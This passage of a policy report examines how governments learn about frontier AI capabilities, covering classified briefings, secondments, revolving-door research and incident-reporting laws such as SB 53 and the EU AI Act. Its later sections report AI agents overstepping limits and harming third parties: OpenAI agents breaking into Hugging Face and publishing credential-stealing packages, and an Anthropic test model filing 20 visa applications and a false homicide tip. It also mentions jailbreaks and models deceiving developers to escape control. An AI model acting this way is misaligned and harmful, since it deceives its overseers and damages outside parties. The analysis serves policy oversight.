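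That new date is useful evidence for outsiders because the two companies know the findings best and have chosen to spend heavily on moving early. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse warned that it was not optional. He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. An organisation deciding how worried to be can learn more from these dates than from the wording of the warnings.

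Outsiders still cannot tell whether officials also used the briefings to restrain research. After VandeHei's report of a requested pause, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency denied slowing AI. But DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. A private request leaves no order for a company to challenge or a legislator to read.

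The case for a pause is that China could steal the results. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's opposing view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Two laboratories made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which supports her view. A pause might still give defenders more time, but they would have to know how to use it.

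### Skilled listeners and people who can act

The Mythos briefings in the spring had the opposite problem. The federal information officers who had to act waited about a month for theirs. Much of what they needed was probably not very secret: how quickly the model found flaws, which software to patch first, and how soon attackers might have something similar. In December, by contrast, the NSA used what it privately knew to issue public instructions, though they were vague.

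The NSA was also unusually well qualified to evaluate what it was told. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. This undersells CAISI's engineers, who found the flaws in ChatGPT agent, but few people outside the NSA could judge a new code-breaking method. Its mathematicians can check an argument line by line, which a listener without technical training cannot do. Such a listener may also not notice what a company has chosen to leave out. Government testing is the obvious way to check a company's account, but it takes longer.

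If a laboratory claimed it could break a type of encryption, officials could test the claim without learning the method. An NSA mathematician could create a key pair, keep the private key and give the laboratory the public key. If the laboratory returned the private key, that would prove it could break keys of that kind. If a full-sized key still took too much computation to break, the two sides could use several smaller ones and measure how the computation required grew with key size. No public account mentions such a test.

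A skilled listener may have its own interests, though. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses and was using them. Whitehouse's word "new" counts against this, but the NCSC learned of the discovery from the NSA. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws it finds. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Including an official whose only job is defence, from CISA for example, would mean that at least one person in the room had no reason to want a flaw left unrepaired.

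Despite these weaknesses, briefings are hard to replace for early and uncertain findings. The laboratories had reportedly not broken any encryption when they warned officials that they might. A company can share a guess like that privately, but would be much more reluctant to publish it, given what a vague government warning did to the cryptocurrency market. A formal report would probably have waited for firmer results. The promise of secrecy also let the companies discuss methods that nobody would want made public.

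### Would a permanent body do better?

Most of these conversations depended on which company knew which official. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. Cybersecurity has older, more regular arrangements, and CSET suggested three that could serve AI laboratories.

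The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA announced in 2021, brings companies and agencies together to plan for attacks and share information about them. It has run AI exercises in which participants talk through an imaginary incident. Such exercises can reveal, before a real incident, that participants don't know whom to call at the NSA. CSET thought the collaborative could take on more intelligence sharing with frontier laboratories.

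The Frontier Model Forum could act as a single point of contact for its member companies. This would save agencies from holding the same meeting many times, but developers outside the Forum would get the information later or not at all.

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, would be the most ambitious of the three. Banking, power and other industries have run such centres for years. Members report attacks, and analysts remove identifying details and warn the other members. Many centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for sharing information with people who need no security clearance. Information marked red stays with the people in the conversation, amber is limited to organisations that need it, green can go to the wider security community, and clear can be shared freely. A bipartisan group of senators raised the idea of an AI centre in 2024, and the administration's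 AI Action Plan recommended one in 2025.

An ISAC would work well for sharing information about attackers' methods, because laboratories gain little by hiding from each other that somebody tried to steal their weights. Since the other members are competitors, it would work badly for unreleased capabilities, and a laboratory that had just found a weakness in encryption would still want to talk to the NSA alone.

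*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center". In American government, a fusion centre is an office where several agencies pool what they know. This would address the failure of the spring more directly than a club of companies, because the knowledge about Mythos was already inside the government. The centre would need staff to write tear-line versions for people without clearances, because otherwise it too would be unable to share what it knew with them.

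The June executive order provides for something more modest, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to collect information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Treasury leads it, together with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and the deadline for setting it up was July 2. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for it.

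## What do secondments and hiring transfer that documents cannot?

An official can leave a classified briefing knowing that a model can break into networks without knowing how to get it to do so. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. A government can acquire it by hiring people from laboratories or through secondments, which are temporary postings after which people return to their employers.

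### Lasers and bombs

The classic evidence is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociologist's study of how British laboratories learned, and sometimes failed, to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it classified until 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

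Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers he mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. Twice, people tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. An official who reads a laboratory's test report and explains it to another agency is in much the same position as that go-between.

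In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins later gave a simple example of what the documents left out. Anybody working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (roughly, its opposition to a sudden change in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could do this without knowing why it mattered.

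Some of the gaps were deliberate, because scientists who felt they were competing would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. One told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A secondee from a laboratory could likewise answer a government's questions and volunteer nothing. Collins admitted that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well.

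*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that making nuclear weapons also depends on skills that pass from person to person. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts that in June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

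The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the delay does not show how much the missing skills mattered. An American case has fewer complications. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes the founding of a second US weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The designers had also chosen novel designs, which would have been risky for anybody.

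Britain's experience suggests that secondments have limits, because people bring home only the part of the work they did. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain took longer to build its copy than the Americans took to build the original.

### The craft of testing a model

In AI testing, the nearest equivalent is elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools and software. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft". The institute cites research in which good elicitation improved performance as much as using five to 20 times more computing power in training would have. A government with unskilled testers could therefore mistake a dangerous model for one a generation older. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that on some tasks elicitation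 made much more difference than the model version did.

Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks. A novice tester would report a score of 30 per cent. An experienced tester reads the 70 failures and notices that in 40 of them the model had found the security hole, but the testing software cut its commands short. Once the tester fixes the software, the model solves 25 more tasks and scores 55 per cent. METR (2024) calls such easily fixed failures "spurious" and tells testers to separate them from real limits. Testers can easily follow this guidance once they recognise the problem, but recognising it takes practice.

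Laboratory staff have had more of that practice with a new model than anyone else, because they have used it for weeks or months, but other people have the skill too. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, since outsiders with better software or different hunches may get more out of it. The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 fits that argument. A government needs some people who know how the laboratories work and others who approach the model differently.

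*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that writing a test hard enough for a frontier model takes deep knowledge of a subject, practical judgment, familiarity with AI failures and skill in designing tests. Few people have all four, and ten thousand weaker evaluators could not replace a hundred very good ones.

Some tacit knowledge is eventually written down or built into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands" and later became a machine that any laboratory could buy. UK AISI has turned part of its craft into a checklist, but treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still developing. Testing models also seems much quicker to learn than bomb design, which Dennis says takes the national laboratories about ten years to teach an excellent astrophysicist. UK AISI was testing unreleased models within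 months of its founding. But a bomb designer's knowledge stays useful for decades, while an engineer who left an AI laboratory in 2024 has never worked on the inside of a current model.

### Ways of moving people

The US government usually borrows staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Act lets federal agencies exchange people with state and local governments, universities, tribal governments and some non-profit bodies for up to two years, extendable to four. A professor can go to CAISI this way, but an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic can't, because the Act doesn't cover businesses.

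Under a separate law for exchanges with companies, the Pentagon can borrow a company's employee for three months to two years, again extendable to four, while the company keeps paying the salary. But the law bars the employee from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to the employer. An Anthropic engineer at the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, therefore couldn't help test an unreleased OpenAI model, though that is perhaps the most useful thing the engineer could do there.

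Pentagon employees can also go to companies under this law, and must then work for the government for twice as long as they were away. In 2019, Congress authorized similar exchanges for the intelligence agencies. Neither law covers the Commerce Department, but CAISI, which is part of that department, could host company staff under a cooperative research agreement like the one it signed with OpenMined, since these agreements let each side contribute people.

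The US Tech Force is a much larger scheme. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) describes a plan to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years, some on leave from companies. Participants can keep their company shares and return to their old jobs, and the government pays them between $135,000 and $195,000 a year, according to Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025). OPM, the government's personnel office, listed OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta and Microsoft among the first partners, but not Anthropic.

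By November 2026, Tech Force had about 500 engineers, roughly half its first target (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). That is still large by federal standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* compares the plan with the Biden administration's AI hiring drive, which brought in around 250 people in a year. The Pentagon has opened its own branch, "War Force" (Graham, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*, 2026), and the June executive order in the Federal Register directed OPM to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

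Tech Force exists mainly to modernise government computer systems, and it favours people early in their careers. A memo quoted in NOTUS's *Silicon Valley Has Bought Into Trump’s ‘Tech Force’* says experienced managers from companies will lead them. Those managers might bring some of a laboratory's tacit knowledge, but public accounts do not show that any came from a frontier model team or went to CAISI.

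In June 2025 the Army recruited more senior people, making four technology executives lieutenant colonels in an Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former research chief; and the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. They were to serve about 120 hours a year and keep their civilian jobs. That is enough time to advise on how to organise a software project, but not to train a testing team. The Army said it would keep them off work that could benefit their companies.

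Britain's NCSC has run a part-time scheme, Industry 100, since 2017. Companies lend the NCSC cybersecurity specialists for between a day a month and a day a week, and continue to pay them. The specialists need security vetting. They keep doing their ordinary jobs, so their knowledge stays current. Because AI changes so quickly, this may be a better model for the field than a two-year full-time secondment.

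| Route | Legal basis | Length | Who pays | Clearance | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company staff lent to the Pentagon | Exchange law | 3 months to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Company | Depends on the post | No access to rivals' valuable secrets |
| Pentagon staff placed in companies | Same law | Same | Pentagon | Depends on the work | Must return for twice the time away |
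| US Tech Force | Temporary federal job | Up to 2 years | Government | Depends on the post | Conflict rules apply, but return is allowed |
| Permanent US hire | Ordinary or special hiring powers | Open-ended | Government | Depends on the post | Limits on later contact with the old agency |
| Part-time US adviser | "Special government employee" status | Up to 130 days a year | Government or nobody | Depends on the work | Lighter conflict rules |
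| Detachment 201 | Army Reserve commission | About 120 hours a year | Army for days served | Secret or above | No work that benefits the employer |
| Industry 100 | Agreement with the NCSC | 1 day a month to 1 day a week | Company | NCSC vetting | Lasting duty of confidentiality |

There is no public record of a frontier laboratory seconding staff to CAISI, UK AISI or the NSA's testing programme, or of any of the three posting a tester inside a laboratory. Weil's part-time commission is the closest known case. Some secondments may be secret, but for now outsiders cannot say how well one would work.

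Permanent hiring has a much better record than secondment. UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI, as its technology chief. It has offered some technical staff packages of up to about £145,000, which is very high for the civil service but far below what leading laboratories pay. These recruits had left their old employers, so they had less reason to protect them than a secondee would.

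But hiring leaves an institute dependent on a few people. Leung stepped back from full-time work in September 2026 for personal reasons. The government kept some of her knowledge by making her the institute's part-time vice-chair and a security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The United States has found it harder even to make such hires, as the Commerce Department's reversal over Collin Burns showed.

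### Do officials go easy on future employers?

People who move between government and industry may favour a company that once employed them or might hire them later. Economists have studied this "revolving door" in other fields, with conflicting results.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large set of public CVs to track American bank regulators as they entered and left government. More regulators left when enforcement was intense, although even more people joined the regulators at those times. If regulators were earning jobs through leniency, more of them should have left for banks when enforcement was weak. The pattern instead fits a "schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated rules make banks want people who understand them. But the study compares staff movements across states and years, so it could easily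 miss an individual examiner who did a favour for one bank.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Its measures of toughness included the damages collected and whether the commission named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had on the whole been tougher, perhaps to show future employers what they could do. The exception was a group based in Washington, which showed some signs of leniency.

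*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among patent examiners. It compared how examiners treated applications from firms that later hired them with how they treated other applications. This is a strong design because the patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random within each technical field. Examiners granted over 10 per cent more patents to their future employers. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality.

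The difference is probably due to who benefits from a lenient decision and who can see it. A law firm that hires a securities lawyer wants someone who wins cases, and court outcomes are public. The firm was also usually not the defendant. A patent examiner has a lot of discretion over an application that few people will read, and the firm that files it benefits directly from leniency. For bank regulators, the incentives are mixed, and the data are too coarse to separate them.

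AI testing has features of both. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak has demonstrated skill very well, and a laboratory might well want to hire that person. But the handful of laboratories that could offer such a job are also the ones being tested. Testers usually work in teams, so each has less discretion than a patent examiner. UK AISI also publishes many of its results under its own name, so a lenient report could embarrass it when someone else breaks the model. But CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, and its testers now work in conditions closer to those of the patent office. There is no evidence that any of them has been lenient with a laboratory.

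### Matt Clifford's two jobs

The most public conflict of 2026 concerned Matt Clifford, who chaired Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, much of it related to AI. Clifford had also built the taskforce that became UK AISI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In January 2025 the prime minister appointed him as an unpaid adviser on AI, with precautions against conflicts of interest, according to the minister's written answer in Clark (2025), *Matt Clifford*.

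Officials learned on July 31, 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. The science minister later told Parliament that officials had assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and agreed precautions in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help it. Anthropic announced him on September 2 as its head of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America, and he planned to keep chairing ARIA.

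Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would stop commercially valuable information from leaking, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions). Clifford decided to resign on September 6. The next day the Business and Trade Committee asked, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), when he had told the secretary of state, whether the government would publish its assessment, and whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies.

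Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper. ARIA was already a paying customer of Anthropic, and both organisations say that ARIA's executives handled that contract without him, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026). Even so, a funding agency's chair sees plans and proposals from Anthropic's possible competitors, and can't forget them after moving to another job.

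Clifford agreed to stay until November 6 under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that period, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the precautions. McDonald described these terms in detail in his letter to Onwurah, but did not include the original assessment or say when a conflict would be too large for recusal. He asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

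The case offers little evidence about how a government could learn what Anthropic knows, because Clifford's job was to deal with governments and the useful knowledge would mostly have gone to the company. Recusal also could not have protected ARIA very well. So much of ARIA's work involves AI that a chair who stepped aside whenever Anthropic's interests were at stake would often have been absent from decisions on one of its most important subjects.

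### Laboratories that hire officials

Anthropic and OpenAI have hired many people who know how governments work. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, months after the institute tested Anthropic's models. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, joined the company the same year to lead its national security policy work. In August 2026 Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who had served in the Obama White House, as its first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

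OpenAI put Paul Nakasone on its board in June 2024, four months after he retired as director of the NSA. It also hired Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official, to lead its national security policy. In Britain, George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI, and Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister, advises Anthropic and Microsoft.

These people can make the other channels work better. Nakasone knows whom to call when a model finds something alarming, and can explain to engineers what an intelligence agency will want to know. A former official can also tell a company how far officials are likely to push and which threats they probably won't carry out. Commenting on Clifford, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that taking detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution.

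Kelly's move is the most relevant to testing, because she knew what her institute could and could not do. She went to work on beneficial uses of AI, not on evaluations, and there is no sign that she misused what she knew. But someone in her position would still know which tests were weak.

American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on specific matters they handled personally, such as a contract. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Neither rule stops them from advising colleagues behind the scenes. British rules also deal with lobbying and the use of privileged information. When the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed Sunak's job, it considered both his past decisions and the information and influence he might offer Anthropic (*Advice Letter*, 2025). It had applied the same test a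 few months earlier to Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff (*Advice Letter*, June 2025). The committee's advice had no legal force.

### What safeguards cost

Every safeguard keeps somebody away from the subject they know best, and recusal does this most directly. Federal employees normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency makes an exception. Suppose CAISI hired 12 testers, four each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With full recusal, eight would be available to test any one company's model, but none of them would have worked at that company. They would still have good general skills, so the loss would be tolerable. A team with only one recruit from a laboratory would lose that person's inside knowledge altogether.

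The problem is worse for people on leave. American criminal law bars officials from matters that affect their own finances or those of an organisation where they have arranged a future job. A Tech Force engineer with OpenAI shares and a job waiting there could not normally help test an OpenAI model. Testing a competitor's model might also be a problem if the result could affect OpenAI's value. People usually lose unvested shares when they leave a company, which is a different obstacle to recruitment. The Justice Department removed it in March 2026, making it easier to hire technologists who keep such ties, according to Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The decision will help recruitment, but more recruits will have a financial interest in test results.

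A cooling-off period bars a former official from certain jobs while their inside knowledge goes out of date. If knowledge of a testing programme lost half its value every six months, three-quarters of that value would be gone after a one-year ban. That protects the agency well, but many engineers would refuse a government job that kept them out of their field for a year afterwards, and others would want higher pay to accept it. A ban might also reduce officials' effort, since the securities study suggests that some work harder because they hope to impress a future employer. Fortune (2026) reports that Tech Force takes the opposite approach, with partner companies promising to consider participants for jobs when their two years end.

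Separating duties probably has the fewest drawbacks. A secondee from a laboratory could build testing software and train government staff on public models, while permanent employees ran the tests on unreleased ones. The secondee would never see a competitor's unreleased model and could not soften a verdict. The government would lose the secondee's judgment on the newest and most puzzling failures, where that judgment is most valuable, though a permanent tester could describe a failure in general terms and ask for advice.

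Sending testers to the laboratories may be better still. A CAISI employee who spent three months with Anthropic's evaluation team would see how its engineers decide that a failure is spurious, as visitors to a working laser saw where the capacitor went. The government would still employ the tester, and a duty to return, like the Pentagon's, would make it harder for the laboratory to hire a good one straight away. The laboratory would have to let an outsider watch it work, but could still withhold whatever the visitor didn't think to ask about. It would also learn something about the government's tests from the visitor's questions. The tester would return knowing some of the company's secrets, so the agency would need the same kind of confidentiality terms it accepts when it borrows a model.

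## What changes when reporting is required by law?

When cooperation is voluntary, a laboratory can decline to host a government tester, hand over an early model, or give a briefing. A legal duty removes that choice, at least formally. How much difference this makes depends partly on how well companies keep voluntary promises.

### What the voluntary promises produced

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. One commitment was to share information, including with governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every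 company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple came last with 13 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, and they got it for signing the 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium set up under the institute's parent body, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of them passed secrets to the government through it.

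These scores are harsher than the evidence strictly allows. The companies had not promised to publish what they told officials, so a company that privately briefed an agency every month would have scored zero. A signed agreement also does not prove that a company shared anything useful. The study does establish that outsiders could not tell whether 14 of the 16 companies had kept this promise.

The companies' safety frameworks, their own policies for handling severe risks, have a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major decisions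 such as pausing development. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among its peers would have scored 54 per cent.

Vague wording matters more now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A promise that the developer "may consider" a pause is almost impossible to break. Such a law also gives careful companies a reason to put less in writing.

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law with its latest model release, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). No fine appears to have followed.

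### The duties compared

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It makes developers report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
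- a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A foreign state could therefore copy an American laboratory's best model, and the laboratory would not have to report it unless somebody got hurt. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that amendments narrowed some reporting categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

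New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027 and define a critical safety incident in the same words (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). New York requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state.

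The European Union's AI Act goes much further, because officials do not have to wait for an incident. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP in training, which gives officials some of the foresight that the early British proposals were meant to provide. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a company's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or officials suspect a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through the company's interface or source code.

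A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | White House demand, October 2026 |
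| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained on more than 10^26 FLOP | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in revenue | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | All AI companies |
| What | Critical safety incidents; large developers also summarise risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, plus documents on request | Incidents involving their models |
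| To whom | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); police or another authority in an emergency | State authorities | AI Office | The federal government and those affected |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | "Immediately" |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Sensitive details that developers redact from published frameworks | Trade secrets and other confidential information | Unspecified |
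| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Unspecified |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is about $1 million, or 26 minutes of sales. The European maximum would be $600 million. To make companies comply, California probably relies less on fines than on embarrassment, which works poorly when the reports are confidential.

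The reports are also short. Under the reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a company gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If the company learns more later, updating the report is optional.

### What companies have filed so far

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of these laws. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena think one could argue that the models deceived OpenAI, but that it would be much harder to show that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They object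 that a company would often have to investigate to answer that question, when the purpose of a report is to let officials decide whether to investigate.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the totals that Cal OES will publish each year, starting in 2027, will be anonymised. California's attorney general is investigating the hack, and OpenAI has asked for a stronger law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

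OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why it was doubtful that even the Act required this. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which the hack did not damage. The Commission's guidelines and the code, which OpenAI has signed, both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

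OpenAI did not report an incident from May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. It has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The European law may therefore have helped produce one report, although OpenAI also told the public about that incident. It did not produce a report on the RubyGems incident, which officials would have wanted.

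The power to ask questions may prove more useful than the duty to report. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, but it let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its agents' behaviour only over 18 days in June and July. The investigators agreed not to examine how effectively the company had responded. The AI Office would not have to accept such terms if the answers bore on compliance with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act 2026* (Karray, 2026). There is no public sign that it has fined a frontier laboratory or forced one to open a model for evaluation.

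### Twenty visa applications

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas on the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department processed none of them and that the model did not hack or compromise its systems. Philadelphia police said separately that they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and published its own account late on October 9.

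That day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force only a few days old, responded publicly that "SI companies", their term for AI companies, "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. They wrote that this process "is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation". They told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and those affected, and to help anyone harmed. The statement did not define an incident or say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose one. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

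The statement cited no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with the laboratories, apparently the White House accord that President Trump had published on September 29. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Trump has called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. A voluntary accord with six companies cannot impose a duty on other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon.

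The public record shows no legal basis for the mandate. The government has powers that might support one. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make laboratories report on their training runs. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps lead the task force, can order companies to answer written questions. The statement mentioned neither power. A company could be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law for giving federal officials a false account, but that law does not require it to report anything.

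Companies may well comply anyway, because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June. A federal appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic from part of its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, to decide how the government should handle AI. According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

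None of the laws in the table would clearly have required Anthropic to report the visa applications. Nobody was hurt, the model misled the State Department rather than its developer, and a public web form is not a breached computer system. A reporting deadline would not have helped much either. Officials heard of the first application about five months after it was submitted, and Anthropic took most of that time to notice it. Similarly, KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests. A deadline that starts on discovery gives companies an incentive not to look hard for incidents. LawAI therefore proposes that California also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting them.

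### Models that stay inside the company

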